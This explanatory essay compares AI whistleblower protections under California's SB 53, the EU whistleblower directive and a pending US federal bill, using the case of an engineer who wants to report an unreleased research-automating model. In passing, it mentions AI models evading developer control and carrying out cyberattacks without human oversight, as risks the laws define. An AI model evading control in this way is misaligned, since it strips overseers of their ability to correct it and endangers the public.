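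*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) limits catastrophic risks to those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Anonymity may not last long, since LawAI notes that companies can probably work out who wrote a report, especially when few people are allowed to use the channel.

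The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and it was due to cover the AI Act from August 2026. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act. People who use it can stay anonymous and still answer the office's follow-up questions. Protection from retaliation comes from the national laws that implement the directive, not from the tool.

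Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, starting with sectors such as nuclear energy, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would add protections for whistleblowers in AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* reports that both are still pending. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on AI whistleblowers.

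| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees; all employees for violations of law | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Breaches of EU law | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to serious dangers |
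| Who can receive it | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Internal channels and public authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues |
| Is disclosure to the press protected? | Not explicitly | Yes, under strict conditions | No |

An employee who sues under California's SB 53 has to show that their report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees because companies rarely write down that they fired someone for speaking up. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is the lawsuit.

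### An engineer with an unreleased model

Suppose an engineer believes that their company's unreleased model can do the work of its researchers. The company has broken no law and has told nobody outside the company. The engineer wants the government to know.

California's law probably wouldn't protect this report, because the ability to do research is not a catastrophic risk in itself. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe, for instance, that the model could evade the company's control and that a single incident could then kill more than 50 people. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety might not be a covered employee either. The law would still apply to the company if it kept the model internal, because the rules cover developing and using a model as well as releasing it. It would also apply if the company trained the model with less computing power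 than the law's threshold, provided another of its models exceeds that threshold.

The engineer might qualify another way. Protection depends on what an employee reasonably believes, even if the belief is wrong. Suppose a large developer promises in its safety framework to take extra precautions once a model can automate research, and the engineer reasonably but mistakenly thinks the company skipped them. Any employee could report that suspected violation to the authorities.

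New York's general whistleblower law is broader. According to LawAI, it covers dangers to public health and safety, and a risk of significant harm to even one person can be enough. The engineer would still have to explain how a model that does research endangers people.

The EU directive would not protect the engineer for making this report, because the engineer has no reason to think the company has broken EU law or is about to. If the engineer learned that the company planned to release the model in Europe without the required safety work, a report to the AI Office could qualify for protection. An engineer employed in San Francisco could probably use the office's reporting tool but might have no protection under any European country's employment law.

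The federal bill comes closest to covering the engineer, but it offers no protection until Congress passes it. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the model posed a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. A general fear that research will speed up might not be specific enough. Evidence that the model was designing cyberattacks faster than the company could review them would make a much stronger case. A report would also qualify if the engineer reasonably believed that weak security could let someone steal the model, which the bill covers separately.

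None of these laws protects a report just because it reveals an important capability. Legislators could change this by requiring companies to tell a regulator when an internal model passes a stated threshold, such as doing half the company's research. Hiding such a model would then be a violation, and California's existing law would protect any employee who reported it. The federal bill would protect them only if the duty were in federal law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose extending the bill to violations of state AI laws, which would remove that limit.

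### Reasonable belief or proven danger

SB 53 and the federal bill both require whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief in their claim instead of proof. An engineer may see only part of the evidence, and by the time anyone can prove that a model will escape control, it may already have done so. However, a company may have to keep employing someone who sent confidential information to officials because of a mistaken theory. The standard limits this problem by excluding people who had no good grounds for their claim.

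The standard also leaves open how likely the danger must be. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no number, so it is unclear whether an employee's reasonable belief that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster would qualify. LawAI worries that this uncertainty, combined with the high threshold for harm, will discourage people from reporting.

SB 53 makes the problem worse by setting a different standard for using its internal channel than for protection from retaliation. A covered employee needs only good faith to submit an anonymous report, but reasonable cause to be protected. Someone could use the channel as the law intends, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

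Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the federal bill. If they stay, a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. Nearly every frontier model has some dangerous abilities, and the phrase would spare officials reports about those the company already has under control. But officials can discard an unnecessary report more easily than an employee can predict how a court will interpret "appropriately".

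### Trade secrets and disclosure to the press

A report about an unreleased model could reveal how the company built it, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict what staff can share. But Senator Chris Coons's office (2025) argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements also deter people from talking to Congress. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it wouldn't help the engineer.

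Confidential reporting to officials can address much of both concerns. The engineer could tell a regulator that the model completed 40 of 50 research tasks and leave out its training methods. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. But LawAI points out that the law does not guarantee confidentiality to whistleblowers who report to the state.

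Disclosure to the press is riskier because nobody can take it back. Gitau and colleagues would protect it only when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The EU directive has similar conditions. This seems a reasonable compromise, since companies and regulators have more reason to answer a report when they know it may become public if they ignore it.

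Outside evaluators need protection too. They may notice that an AI company reported only its favourable results, but because they work for another organisation, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects them from retaliation by the company. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

### Compensation and rewards

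The federal bill would give successful whistleblowers their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. An engineer earning $300,000 a year who spent a year out of work would get $600,000 in back pay, but might lose unvested shares worth far more. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover shares explicitly. They also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

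Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill provides for rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Rewards could persuade people to risk their careers, but they might also encourage weak reports or lead someone to delay reporting a violation in the hope of a larger reward.

Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine would also work badly for AI. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, so even 30% of the maximum would be $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo risked. The engineer with the unreleased model would get nothing, because the company has broken no law and would not be fined. A fund that covered legal costs and lost income would help in such cases without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

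### Expertise and false alarms

Someone who receives the engineer's report has to judge whether the model can replace researchers or has only done well on a narrow test. LawAI warns that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services need specialist staff for this kind of work. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and it is unclear whether the emergency office can make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 lets both offices send reports to the federal government, so they could ask CAISI, the federal testing centre, for a technical opinion. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it employs AI specialists and can request information from companies.

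Expertise also reduces the work that false alarms create. Suppose an office receives 100 reports, ten of which concern real dangers. If a quick review flags nine of those ten and 18 of the 90 mistaken reports, the office has to investigate 27 cases, a third of which are real. Investigating two false alarms for every real danger would be worthwhile if each danger could kill dozens of people. An office without technical staff might have to investigate all 100 reports or guess which ones matter.

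If false alarms lead to frequent investigations, a company might tell fewer employees about its strongest models, leaving fewer people able to report a real danger. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government-run AGI project includes an internal channel that might prevent some of these alarms. The channel would have to resolve safety disagreements, not just record them, and a representative would argue the employee's case so that the employee could stay anonymous. An engineer who used the channel might learn that the model had failed most of its research tasks, or might find that managers had no good answer and go to a regulator with a stronger case.
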